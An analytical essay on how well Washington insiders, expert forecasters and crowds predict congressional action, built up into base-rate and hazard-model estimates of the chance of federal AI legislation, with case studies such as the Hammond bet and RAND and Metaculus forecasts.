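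The farm bill shows that an overdue bill can stay overdue for years. Most staff expected Congress to pass it in 2023, but they were wrong by at least three years. Congress put some farm programs into the 2025 tax law, and the rest became known as "Farm Bill 2.0". In November 2025, 51% of staff thought a farm bill was likely in 2026. *Clock is ticking on Farm Bill 2.0* (Wyant, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still fighting over food aid and livestock rules in early December 2026. Congressional leaders then reached a compromise that could pass before Christmas, according to *Farm Bill 2.0 could arrive by Christmas* (Bergmeier, 2026). The November 2025 forecast may therefore still prove correct.

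If insiders expect an AI bill this year and it doesn't pass, it won't necessarily pass next year. The top items in 2023 were bills that people in Washington regard as "must-pass", as Marijuana Moment pointed out at the time. Aviation programs expire, the Pentagon needs money every year, and a lapse hurts people in every state. No such deadline forces Congress to regulate AI. That makes an AI bill more like the rail safety and marijuana banking bills, which had supporters in both parties but never became law. Staff gave AI regulation low odds in 2023, and they were right about that year and the rest of that Congress.

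### The 2026 elections

In March 2026, LSG asked K Street respondents which party would win each chamber of Congress in November. They picked the Democrats to win the House, by 91% to 9%, and the Republicans to win the Senate, by 82% to 18%, according to Punchbowl News. The Democrats won both chambers. The day after the election, Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they had taken at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats.

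The Republicans' loss of the Senate had "seemed unlikely earlier this year", according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026). But in mid-March, while the survey was under way, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave the Democrats a 51% chance of winning the Senate and an 84% chance of winning the House.

| Event | K Street | Score | Kalshi | Score |
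|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win the House | 91% | 0.01 | 84% | 0.03 |
| Democrats win the Senate | 18% | 0.67 | 51% | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.34 | | 0.13 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the lobbyists because they had to name a winner, so even a slight lean toward the Republicans counted as predicting a Republican win. Still, well-informed people who saw an even race should have split more evenly than 82 to 18. Wishful thinking can't explain the result either, since 76% of the Democratic lobbyists also expected the Republicans to keep the Senate.

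A more likely explanation is that lobbyists were slow to give up the conventional view that the Senate map favored Republicans. The share of K Street respondents who expected a Democratic Senate rose from 7% in October 2025 to 18% in March. In *Betting Markets Now Favor Democrats To Win Senate in ’26*, Draeger (2026) reports that the market's odds of a Republican Senate fell from about 70% to 50% over roughly the same period, because Ohio, Texas and Alaska had become competitive. Democrats went on to win Ohio and Texas.

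Party loyalty affected predictions about individual senators. Only 23% of Republican lobbyists thought Susan Collins of Maine was likely to retire or lose, compared with 69% of Democrats, and she lost. Republicans were also more likely to expect the defeat or retirement of Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, who won. Punchbowl News' *K Street* reported that 52% of respondents picked Senator John Cornyn to beat Ken Paxton in the Texas Republican primary, but Paxton became the nominee. Canvass respondents did better in 2025, when large majorities of both staff and lobbyists correctly predicted the winners of the governors' races in New Jersey and Virginia.

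Lobbyists have no special access to voters, so these errors don't show that they misread committees. But a forecast about AI legislation in 2027 depends on who controls Congress. A lobbyist who made one in March 2026 would probably have assumed a Republican Senate, and the rest of the forecast would have depended on that.

### Experts, generalists and simple rules

Political experts did not do especially well either in the best-known long study of their forecasts, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Beginning in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 they had made about 82,000 forecasts. They typically gave the probabilities that something, such as economic growth or political repression, would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

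Tetlock compared experts' forecasts with simple rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent trend. On average, the experts did no better than these rules and worse than formal statistical models. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-read people from other fields. How the experts thought mattered more than their specialty. Those who drew on many ideas and were willing to change their minds beat those who explained everything with one big theory.

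Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, most of which had an answer within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and found that a small group were consistently more accurate than the rest. These "superforecasters" were mostly generalists with no inside information. Training and teamwork also improved forecasts.

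The tournament is good evidence that careful outsiders can forecast politics, but much weaker evidence that inside knowledge, such as classified information, is useless. Superforecasters are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by 30%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that this comparison mixed up differences between the two groups with differences in how their answers were combined.

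A more recent comparison comes from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters (skilled generalists) took part. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on questions in the experts' own fields, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

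Individual participants still failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions about new laws are often like that too. A forecaster who always says "no law this year" will miss every law that passes, but will usually be right without knowing anything about Congress. That is why the flat 5% forecast compares so well with the staff's forecasts in 2023.

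Combining people's answers improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of person. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The Canvass also combines many opinions, but it collects answers in words rather than probabilities, so it may lose much of the benefit.

Knowledge of the field seemed to help when events moved quickly. The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on four benchmarks, but the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 25%, while the superforecasters gave them 10%. None of the 38 questions was about Congress, so we can't tell from the study whether a staffer would forecast a bill better than a skilled outsider.

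### Short horizons and procedure

Defenders of insiders can reply that the questions in most of these tests are the wrong ones. A chief of staff has no special insight into what the world will look like in five years or who will win Iowa, but does learn on the job whether a bill has the votes and who is blocking it. That knowledge is most useful over the next few weeks or months. Tetlock's results are consistent with part of this argument, since his experts did better on short-range questions than on long-range ones, where their accuracy fell toward chance.

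The Canvass also provides some support. In May 2023, 57% of K Street respondents were confident that party leaders would reach a deal on the debt limit, and Biden signed one in June. That November, 73% of staff thought Mike Johnson, the new speaker, would keep his job until the end of that Congress, and he did. Staff also became more confident in their forecast of a 2025 shutdown as it approached.

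Insiders also doubted bills that had strong support in committee. In June 2023 the Senate Banking Committee almost unanimously approved the RECOUP Act, which would have let regulators claw back pay from executives of failed banks. That month, 61% of senior staff and 55% of K Street respondents said it would not become law in that Congress. Most of both groups said the same of the marijuana banking bill, which had also cleared the committee with support from both parties. Neither became law. People who work in Congress know that a committee can approve a bill that the other chamber has no interest in. AI bills can likewise attract headlines after a successful markup and then fail to advance. But a base rate would have led to the same forecasts, so these cases do not prove that the insiders knew anything extra.

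The evidence from cryptocurrency legislation is suggestive, but the respondents changed between surveys. In November 2025, 56% of staff thought Congress was likely to pass a market structure bill in 2026. By March, only 26% of K Street respondents did. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15 (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026) and was still pending in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). The later forecast looks better so far. Lobbyists may have learned something over the winter, or been more pessimistic than staff all along.

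The 2023 shutdown question is the hardest case for the defenders to explain. It concerned procedure, the deadline was days away, and the respondents worked in the building where the vote would take place, yet 92% of them were wrong. The outcome depended on whether McCarthy would risk his job by relying on Democratic votes, and few people outside his office could have known whether he would.

A fair test would ask insiders and skilled outsiders how likely the same bills are to pass, as percentages, on the same day and with the same written rules for what counts as passing. It would repeat the questions several times, from a year to a week before each deadline. If access to lawmakers helps, the insiders' lead in accuracy should grow as the deadline approaches. The Canvass can't show this because it has no comparable group of outsiders and its questions about bills rarely keep the same wording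 for long.

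## How often and how fast Congress passes laws of this kind

In recent Congresses, about 2% to 4% of bills have become law. Forecasters of AI regulation need the chance that Congress will pass any law on the subject, which is much more likely than the passage of a particular bill. Estimates of the chance of any such law range from about 2% a year to more than 30%, depending on which past laws the forecaster treats as similar.

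### The share of bills that become law

About 4% of the bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 became law (2,513 of nearly 70,000), according to John Nay's *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016). Nay trained a model on past Congresses and used it to predict which bills in the next one would become law. For newly introduced bills, facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party predicted enactment better than the text did. The latest text was the better predictor once a bill had been in Congress for a while, probably because members seldom rewrite a bill that has little chance of passing.

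The share has varied a lot over time. The next table combines House and Senate counts from Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024).

| Congress | Bills introduced | Public laws | Share | Pages per law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 10,797 | 906 | 8.4% | 2.5 |
| 1967–68 | 26,460 | 640 | 2.4% | 3.6 |
| 1987–88 | 9,588 | 713 | 7.4% | 6.8 |
| 2007–08 | 11,179 | 460 | 4.1% | 16.7 |
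| 2021–22 | 15,234 | 362 | 2.4% | 24.1 |

The share of bills that became law was the same in 1967–68 as in 2021–22, although the earlier Congress passed nearly twice as many laws. House rules in the 1960s and 1970s limited how many members could cosponsor a bill, so members filed many identical copies, nearly all of which were bound to fail. The share therefore depends on how members file bills as well as on how many laws Congress passes.

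The passage rate for individual bills is also a poor guide to whether Congress will pass any law on a subject. If members introduced 100 AI bills, each with a 2% chance of passing, and the bills' fates were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. That is far too high, because the bills face the same committee chairs, the same dispute over state laws and the same president. If one fails for those reasons, most of the others will too. The true figure is between 2% and 87%, a range too wide to be useful.

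Much of a failed bill's text can also become law through a different bill. In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff proposed much stronger federal powers over car safety, but his bill stalled in committee. Early in 1966 the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill with much of the same language and got it passed as the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* uses this example to show why tracking bills can be a poor way to track ideas. A forecaster who followed only Ribicoff's bill would have recorded a failure, even though the same Congress created federal car safety regulation.

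### Bills inside other bills

LegBranch, drawing on two decades of legislation, reports that about half of the bills that become law are "hitchhikers", whose text Congress inserts into another bill. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) found in *More Effective Than We Thought* that more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. The practice has since grown. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, though this varies by policy area.

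Congress enacted 61 bills in 2025, or 196 counting those passed as part of other bills, according to the tracking site GovTrack in The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025). The annual defense bill alone included 40 other bills, some on subjects far from defense, such as first aid kits for police.

The National Archives' official list, *119th Congress*, has 72 public laws for the 2025 session, including some that the president signed after GovTrack's count. Twenty-two of them merely cancelled federal agency rules. The defense bill took up 1,259 of the session's 2,008 pages.

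Congress has used defense bills to regulate private business. The bill signed in August 2018 tightened the review of foreign investments and gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The bill for fiscal year 2021 contained the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to report their true owners to the Treasury. It also contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal AI research but placed no duties on AI companies.

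President Trump vetoed that defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, the only override of his first term. Brookings counts ten vetoes in that Congress. A president can therefore find it harder to block an AI provision in a defense bill than in a bill of its own, provided that negotiators keep it in.

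Provisions in the Senate's version of the defense bill often don't make it into the final law. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but the final bill left it out. In November 2026 the Senate's draft included a bill to let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms, and it was not yet clear whether the final version would keep it (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

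Presidents usually sign the defense bill in the second half of December, when many other bills pass. The Congress that ended in January 2025 enacted 274 laws, the fewest in GovTrack's database according to TribLive, and 115 of them have higher numbers than the defense bill signed on December 23, 2024. Legis1 counted 101 laws enacted by the current Congress after 534 days. Five months later, on November 20, 2026, the highest law number in the U.S. Senate's *Commonly Searched for Legislation (119th Congress)* (2026) was 111. The small number of new laws by November is therefore weaker evidence against an AI law this year than it seems, at least for provisions that negotiators are already discussing.

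### Technology regulation

Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* observed that Congress "has always had a hard time passing laws regulating tech". Privacy is the standard example. The FTC recommended a law on online privacy in May 2000, and more than 26 years later Congress still hasn't passed a general one. It came closest in July 2022, when a House committee approved a comprehensive bill by 53 votes to 2, but House leaders never brought it to the floor. Two years later, a House committee chair cancelled a privacy markup minutes before it was due to start.

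Legislation on children's online safety is further along but has also stalled. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children, while the Senate bill would impose a stricter "duty of care".

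A Senate committee then approved the Senate bill unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). By October the two sides still had no agreement (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). Each chamber has now passed a bill on the subject by a wide margin, and counting supporters would have suggested a law by 2024, but the two chambers have never passed the same bill in the same Congress.

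The TikTok law of 2024 passed much faster. It required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. Sponsors introduced the bill on March 5, the House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65, and President Biden signed it on April 24, 50 days after its introduction. But the effort to force a sale had begun in 2020, when Trump tried to do it by executive order. The Senate also seemed in no hurry to take up the bill until House leaders added a revised version to an aid package for Ukraine and Israel that most senators badly wanted to pass.

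The TikTok ban took effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it, but Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

Despite these failures and delays, Congress has passed quite a few narrower technology laws. An incomplete count from 1996 to 2025 finds at least ten that created new duties or prohibitions for online businesses or their users:

- the Communications Decency Act (1996)
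- the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (both 1998)
- the CAN-SPAM Act on junk email (2003)
- a law against processing payments for illegal online gambling (2006)
- the BOTS Act on automated ticket buying (2016)
- FOSTA, on sex trafficking through websites (2018)
- the INFORM Consumers Act on anonymous sellers in online marketplaces (2022)
- the TikTok law (2024)
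- the TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025)

The ten laws amount to about one every three years, and five of them passed inside larger bills. Congress has passed no general privacy law, so the observed rate for one is zero. Zero is a poor forecast because it implies that such a law could never pass. A common remedy is to count half an event or one event instead of none, which gives a rate of 0.5/26 to 1/26, or about 2% to 4% a year.

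| Reference class | Record | Laws per year |
|---|---|---|
| General privacy law, since 2000 | 0 in 26 years | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Narrower laws on online businesses or users, 1996–2025 | At least 10 in 30 years | 0.33 or more |
| Binding AI measures, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 | 1 borderline law in 4 years | 0.25 |
| Ambitious AI measures, over the same period | 0 in 4 years | 0.13 to 0.25 |

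The rate in the last row is nearly worthless as an estimate. It is higher than the rate for privacy only because four years without a law is weaker evidence than 26 years without one. An ambitious AI measure would run into the same disputes as a general privacy law, and large companies would bear the costs of either, so its yearly rate in normal times is probably closer to 2% to 4% than to 25%. A ban on one harmful use of AI belongs with the narrower laws, and a 20% or 30% chance of passing each year is plausible.

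### Laws after a shock

Congress sometimes moves much faster after a disaster. The table counts the days from a widely recognized starting event to the president's signature.

| Law | Starting event | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | August 1, 1946 | 360 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2, 2001 | July 30, 2002 | 240 |
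| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | July 21, 2010 | 674 |
| CARES Act | World Health Organization calls COVID-19 a pandemic, March 11, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 16 |

The two laws that passed fastest are the least like AI regulation. The CARES Act mostly handed out money, about $2 trillion, and the PATRIOT Act mostly expanded the government's surveillance and investigative powers. The other three placed lasting controls on a technology or an industry, and took between eight months and almost two years.

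The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the nearest precedent for an ambitious AI measure. It made the federal government the only legal owner of material for nuclear bombs and put a civilian commission in charge of it. Even after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Congress took a year to pass it. The first bill stalled after scientists who had worked on the bomb lobbied against it because they thought it gave the military too much control. Congress passed Senator Brien McMahon's alternative instead.

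How fast Congress appears to act depends on which event you count from. Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, became law 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy but only 35 days after WorldCom disclosed its own accounting fraud in June 2002. The House had already passed a milder bill in April, and the Senate was working on a tougher one. The WorldCom scandal made opposition very difficult, and it was decisive partly because senators had a bill ready, which they passed 97 to 0 within three weeks.

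The table includes only shocks that led to a law, and many have not. The rail safety bill that followed a toxic derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, failed, as did the RECOUP Act, a response to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number it needed. Congress passed a gun law in June 2022, 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, but nearly ten years and many other mass shootings after Sandy Hook.

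Four prominent shocks in digital technology were the Equifax data breach of 2017, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data in 2018, the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, and the leak of Facebook's internal research on teenagers that autumn. Only the pipeline attack led fairly directly to a new regulatory law. In March 2022, 312 days after the attack, Congress used a spending bill to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The count rises to two of the four if a 2018 provision that made credit bureaus freeze people's files for free counts as a response to the Equifax breach.

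Four cases chosen from memory can't establish how often Congress responds to a shock with a law. A researcher could get a better estimate by first listing shocks according to a fixed rule, such as every technology story that led the national news for a week, and then looking up what Congress did about each.

### Long stability and policy windows

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain this mixture of deadlock and haste in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it describes species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once. It leaves the rest to small communities of specialists, agencies and companies that broadly agree on how to think about those subjects and can absorb or deflect most criticism.

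The arrangement breaks down when the public starts to see the subject differently and new committees, courts or agencies take it up. Attention then grows, because a hearing produces news coverage, which gives other politicians a reason to hold hearings. Civilian nuclear power was one of Baumgartner and Jones's main examples. For two decades officials and the industry presented it as cheap, clean progress, but after critics made safety the issue, their allies in Congress, the courts and the states took control from its promoters.

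The theory gives forecasters reason to distrust averages. If Congress passes one law on a subject in 20 years, the yearly average is 5%, but the chance may be 1% in most years and 50% in the few when the subject gets wide attention. The theory is much less useful for identifying those few years in advance. A critic can fairly object that almost any history fits a theory of long stability interrupted by sudden change, unless the theory also specifies when the change will come.

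John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is more useful for that purpose. Kingdon based it largely on 247 interviews with insiders who worked on health and transportation, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. He described three "streams" that run mostly independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join all three.

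Windows for passing laws close quickly because people may feel they have dealt with the problem, the news may move on, or the officials who cared may leave their jobs. This has already happened once with AI. Axios reported that by the fall of 2024 the initial urgency about guardrails had faded as both parties turned to competition with China. Party leaders were by then negotiating a year-end package focused on research and development, and even that did not pass.

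Some chances to pass a law come every year, with the defense bill and spending deadlines. Insiders can often tell whether an AI proposal is ready for the next one, meaning it has agreed text, a sponsor on the right committee and no known objector in the Senate. Other chances follow disasters, which insiders are usually no better than anyone else at predicting.

### A model with ordinary years and shocks

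A simple formula combines the two routes to a law. Let *h* be the hazard rate without shocks, meaning the chance per year that a law passes if none has passed yet. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of shocks per year, and *q* the chance that a shock leads to a binding law. Shocks then add λ*q* to the hazard, for a total of *h* + λ*q*.

To get the chance over *T* years, divide each year into *n* short periods. The chance of no law in one period is about 1 − (*h* + λ*q*)/*n*, and the chance of none in all *nT* periods is that number raised to the power *nT*. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches exp(−(*h* + λ*q*)*T*). The chance of at least one law is therefore:

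P = 1 − exp(−(*h* + λ*q*)*T*)

Suppose the ordinary hazard is 5% a year, a little above the estimate for privacy. Suppose also that a major AI shock happens every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and that one in five leads to a law (*q* = 0.2). Over two years:

P = 1 − exp(−(0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 2) = 1 − exp(−0.30) = 26%

The shocks contribute twice as much to the hazard as ordinary lawmaking, so the result is sensitive to *q*, about which there is very little evidence.

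| Chance that a shock yields a law (*q*) | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 22% | 39% | 71% |

The inputs must refer to the same kind of law. A forecaster who wants the odds of licensing or mandatory outside testing needs lower values than one who would count any ban on a harmful use of AI. With an ordinary hazard of 1% and a *q* of 0.1, for instance, the two-year chance falls to 11%. Using the rate of 0.33 for narrow internet laws as *h* and then adding shocks would double-count the laws that followed shocks.

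The formula treats a law as passing on the day of the shock. If Congress takes 240 days, as it did after Enron, a shock in the last eight months of the period comes too late to produce a law within it. Replacing *T* with *T* minus 0.66 years in the shock term lowers the two-year estimate from 26% to 21%. If Congress took 674 days, as it did with Dodd-Frank, hardly any new shock would lead to a law in time, and the estimate would drop to about 11%.

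A shock that has already happened has to be counted separately, because its arrival is certain. If it has a 20% chance of producing a law within the two years, the total chance of a law becomes 1 − 0.8 × exp(−0.30), or 41%. The alarm over AI safety in September 2026 may be such a shock.

The model also assumes that shocks are independent and all have the same odds. But if Congress does nothing after one AI disaster, that is a sign that *q* was lower than the forecaster thought. The hazard also varies over the year and peaks each December, so the formula works better for a span of several years than for a particular month.

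Insiders can help with some of the inputs. Committee and leadership staff are well placed to estimate *h*, and can improve the guess at *q* by saying whether a bill is ready, who would try to block it and whether the president would sign it after a disaster. But how often AI causes a shock (λ) depends on the technology, the people who misuse it and the press. Security researchers and engineers are more likely than lobbyists to have useful views about λ, and an insider who sounds confident about all the inputs is probably guessing at that one.

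### Where a bill loses its chances

Another way to estimate the ordinary hazard is to follow a bill through each stage it must survive. The forecasting site 535.fyi does this for individual bills. In June 2026 it assessed the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, a Republican bill that a House committee had approved by 37 votes to 7. The page, 535.fyi's *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026), gives a 7% chance of a House floor vote, a 99% chance of passing if that vote happens, and a 17% chance of then getting through the Senate and past the president:

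0.07 × 0.99 × 0.17 = 0.012, or about 1%

Raising the bill's chance of winning a House floor vote from 99% to 100% would barely change its chance of becoming law, but guaranteeing that the vote takes place would raise that chance from 1% to 17%. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplied chances into a sum, getting a floor vote accounts for about 60% of the bill's improbability, the Senate and the president for nearly all the rest, and winning the House vote for less than 1%.

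535.fyi's *AI–WISE Act* estimated a 12% chance of becoming law for a bill that had already passed the House. It put the bill's chance of getting 60 votes at 69% if the Senate took it up, so most of the remaining doubt was again about whether the Senate would do so. Official counts also show that few of the bills passed by one chamber in early and mid-2026 had passed the other by August. According to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), the House passed 291 of its own bills between January and August and the Senate passed 77, but the two chambers together passed only 41 of each other's. That is about one in nine, though the proportion usually rises in the December rush.

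535.fyi's models are much better at predicting how members will vote than whether a bill will become law. In tests on five past Congresses, described in the site's *Track record* (2026), the model of members' votes reduced the average squared error by 66% to 76% compared with using the base rate. The estimate of whether a bill would become law reduced it by only 9% to 13%. None of the site's live forecasts had resolved when it published those figures. Public data such as party and past votes are evidently much more useful for predicting members' votes than for predicting what leaders will schedule, which leaders' aides may already know.

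Estimates for single bills leave out provisions that become law as part of a larger bill. 535.fyi counts a bill that never gets a vote as a failure when the Congress ends, even if its full text became law inside the defense bill. For an AI provision, a forecaster should estimate the chance of passage through the defense bill separately, then combine it with the chance of passage as a separate bill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provision has a 1% chance as a separate bill, a 20% chance of getting into one chamber's defense bill and, if it does, a 25% chance of surviving the final negotiations. Its chance of passing through the defense bill is then 5%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6% a year, and nearly all of that depends on the defense negotiators.

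## A bet and a forecasting crowd on federal AI law

In August 2023 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, bet that Congress would pass major AI regulation within 17 months. The odds made sense only if he gave it a two-thirds chance, and he lost. In 2025 a crowd of forecasters with no special access to Congress gave a law of roughly that kind a 1% chance of passing before 2026, and the crowd was right. These results don't show that outsiders forecast better than insiders, because the forecasts covered different years and defined regulation differently, and almost any pessimist would have done well on the crowd's question.

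### The odds Hammond accepted

Hammond announced the bet in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). His opponent, Ezra Brodey, would pay him $400 if Congress passed a qualifying bill and the president signed it by January 10, 2025. Otherwise Hammond would pay Brodey $800. The deadline fell a week after the congressional term ended, which gave the president time to sign bills Congress passed in December.

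If *p* is the chance of such a law, Hammond's expected gain in dollars is:

400*p* − 800(1 − *p*) = 1,200*p* − 800

This is zero when *p* is two-thirds. Below that, Hammond should expect to lose money.

Yet he wrote in the same post that the chance of major AI legislation in the next 12 to 18 months "may not be high in absolute terms", which is hard to square with a chance of two-thirds. If he thought the chance was, say, 40%, his expected loss was $320. Perhaps he thought the attention was worth a few hundred dollars, since the post ends by urging readers to get their policy ideas ready. Or he may have thought the bet defined major regulation broadly enough to make a win likely.

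A bet like this one shows only a limit on the probability each side assigns. Brodey could have put the chance at 5% or 60% and still had good reason to accept. Lobbyists were much less hopeful than Hammond's odds implied. When LSG asked them in late 2023 about nearly the same deadline, 21% thought Congress was likely to act on AI.

### Hammond's argument

Hammond's main argument was that Congress's recent past is a bad guide to its future. As in the theory of punctuated equilibrium, a long quiet period can end abruptly, so "no change" can be the best single guess even when a very large change has a substantial chance of happening. He pointed to the CARES Act, which nobody could have predicted from the legislative calendar two months earlier. He thought Americans were about as aware of AI in 2023 as they had been of COVID-19 in early 2020. He expected that within 12 to 18 months an event would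 make the power of AI obvious to everyone, as the news that Tom Hanks had COVID did for the pandemic. He didn't know what the event would be, but he saw many candidates, including scams, cyberattacks and much better models.

He also argued that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If people in Washington think nothing will pass, they don't prepare for a law, and then nothing passes. Similarly, a belief that Congress is about to act can lead it to act.

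Hammond also gave reasons he might lose his bet. Congress usually does nothing, especially on a subject where it has had no time to build a consensus. It still had to finish its defense and aviation bills. And 2024 was an election year, when members spend their time campaigning and the parties have less reason to cooperate.

He had an answer to each point. Party leaders can drop their schedule when they want to, as they did in 2020, another election year and one of the most productive in modern times. Democrats seemed likely to lose the Senate, so they had a reason to hurry. Both parties might want rules on deepfakes before people voted, and AI companies were themselves asking for regulation. AI rules could also be attached to the defense bill. The version the Senate passed in July 2023 mentioned artificial intelligence 131 times.

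These are good reasons to put the chance above the base rate, but not to put it at two-thirds. Suppose ordinary lawmaking gave a 10% chance over the 17 months, and a shock would lead to a law in time in 70% of cases, which is generous given how Congress has responded to past shocks. To reach two-thirds, the chance of a shock would have to be about 90%:

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 67%

The 131 mentions are also weaker evidence than they sound. Hammond's two examples were a Pentagon contest for detecting deepfakes and a chief AI officer at the State Department, neither of which would regulate a company.

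No AI event on the scale of the pandemic occurred before the deadline. Democrats lost the Senate in November 2024 but passed no AI regulation before giving up control, and Congress passed no law on election deepfakes. The broad public alarm that Hammond expected came in September 2026, about 20 months too late for his bet. He may still turn out to be right about how Congress would come to act on AI, though later than he predicted.

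### The terms and the outcome

The bet's definition of "Major AI Regulation" was very broad. Manifold's *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, a market on a site where people bet mostly with play money, lists 20 kinds of provision under seven headings, and any one provision would have been enough. They include a right to have personal data erased from AI systems, a duty for chatbots to reveal that they are AI, and audits for bias. The provisions' chances of passing were far from independent, because most would have had to get past the same few leaders and committees. If they had been independent, a chance of just over 5% for each would have given a two-thirds chance that at least one would pass.

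Some of the terms were vague enough to dispute. One was "guidelines or standards" for testing AI in fields where human safety is at risk, which did not have to be binding. A paragraph in a defense bill requiring an agency to write voluntary guidelines for medical AI might have qualified, though few people would call it major regulation.

Congress passed nothing by the deadline that clearly met the terms, so Hammond owed Brodey $800. Neither man seems to have published an account of the payment. In November 2024, one of the main AI bills still pending was the CREATE AI Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Can the CREATE AI Act Pass the Finish Line?* (2024). It would have given researchers shared computing resources without regulating anyone. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act 129 days after the deadline, too late for Hammond to argue that it met the criterion for "targeted bans" on high-risk uses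 of AI.

### The crowd's forecast for 2025

The RAND Forecasting Initiative question mentioned earlier had much tighter rules. It excluded executive orders, agency rules under existing law, and general privacy or cybersecurity laws that affect AI. It also excluded research funding, committees to study AI, and provisions that only define it. If the rules didn't settle a case, the organizers would decide it by the "spirit" of the question.

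The crowd's final forecast of 1% isn't very impressive, because by late December anyone could see that no such bill was about to pass. Its earlier forecasts are a better test. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of about 4% on May 1, 2025, with eight months to go. The RAND Forecasting Initiative reports that it had fallen to 1% by July 17, with more than five months left, and was still 1% in August, September and December.

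A 4% chance over eight months works out to about 6% a year, and a 1% chance from mid-July to the end of the year works out to about 2% a year. Those rates are close to the 2% to 4% a year estimated from the history of general privacy laws. The forecasters may have reasoned from similar history, or they may just have seen no bill that looked likely to pass.

Other crowds did much worse early in the year. In January 2025, *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* on Metaculus, a site where anyone can submit probabilities, showed a 65% chance of a bill before 2026, based on 25 forecasters. By September the figure had dropped to 5%, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The January forecast has a Brier score of 0.42 and the September one 0.0025. A company planning its year in January would have had only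 the less accurate forecast.

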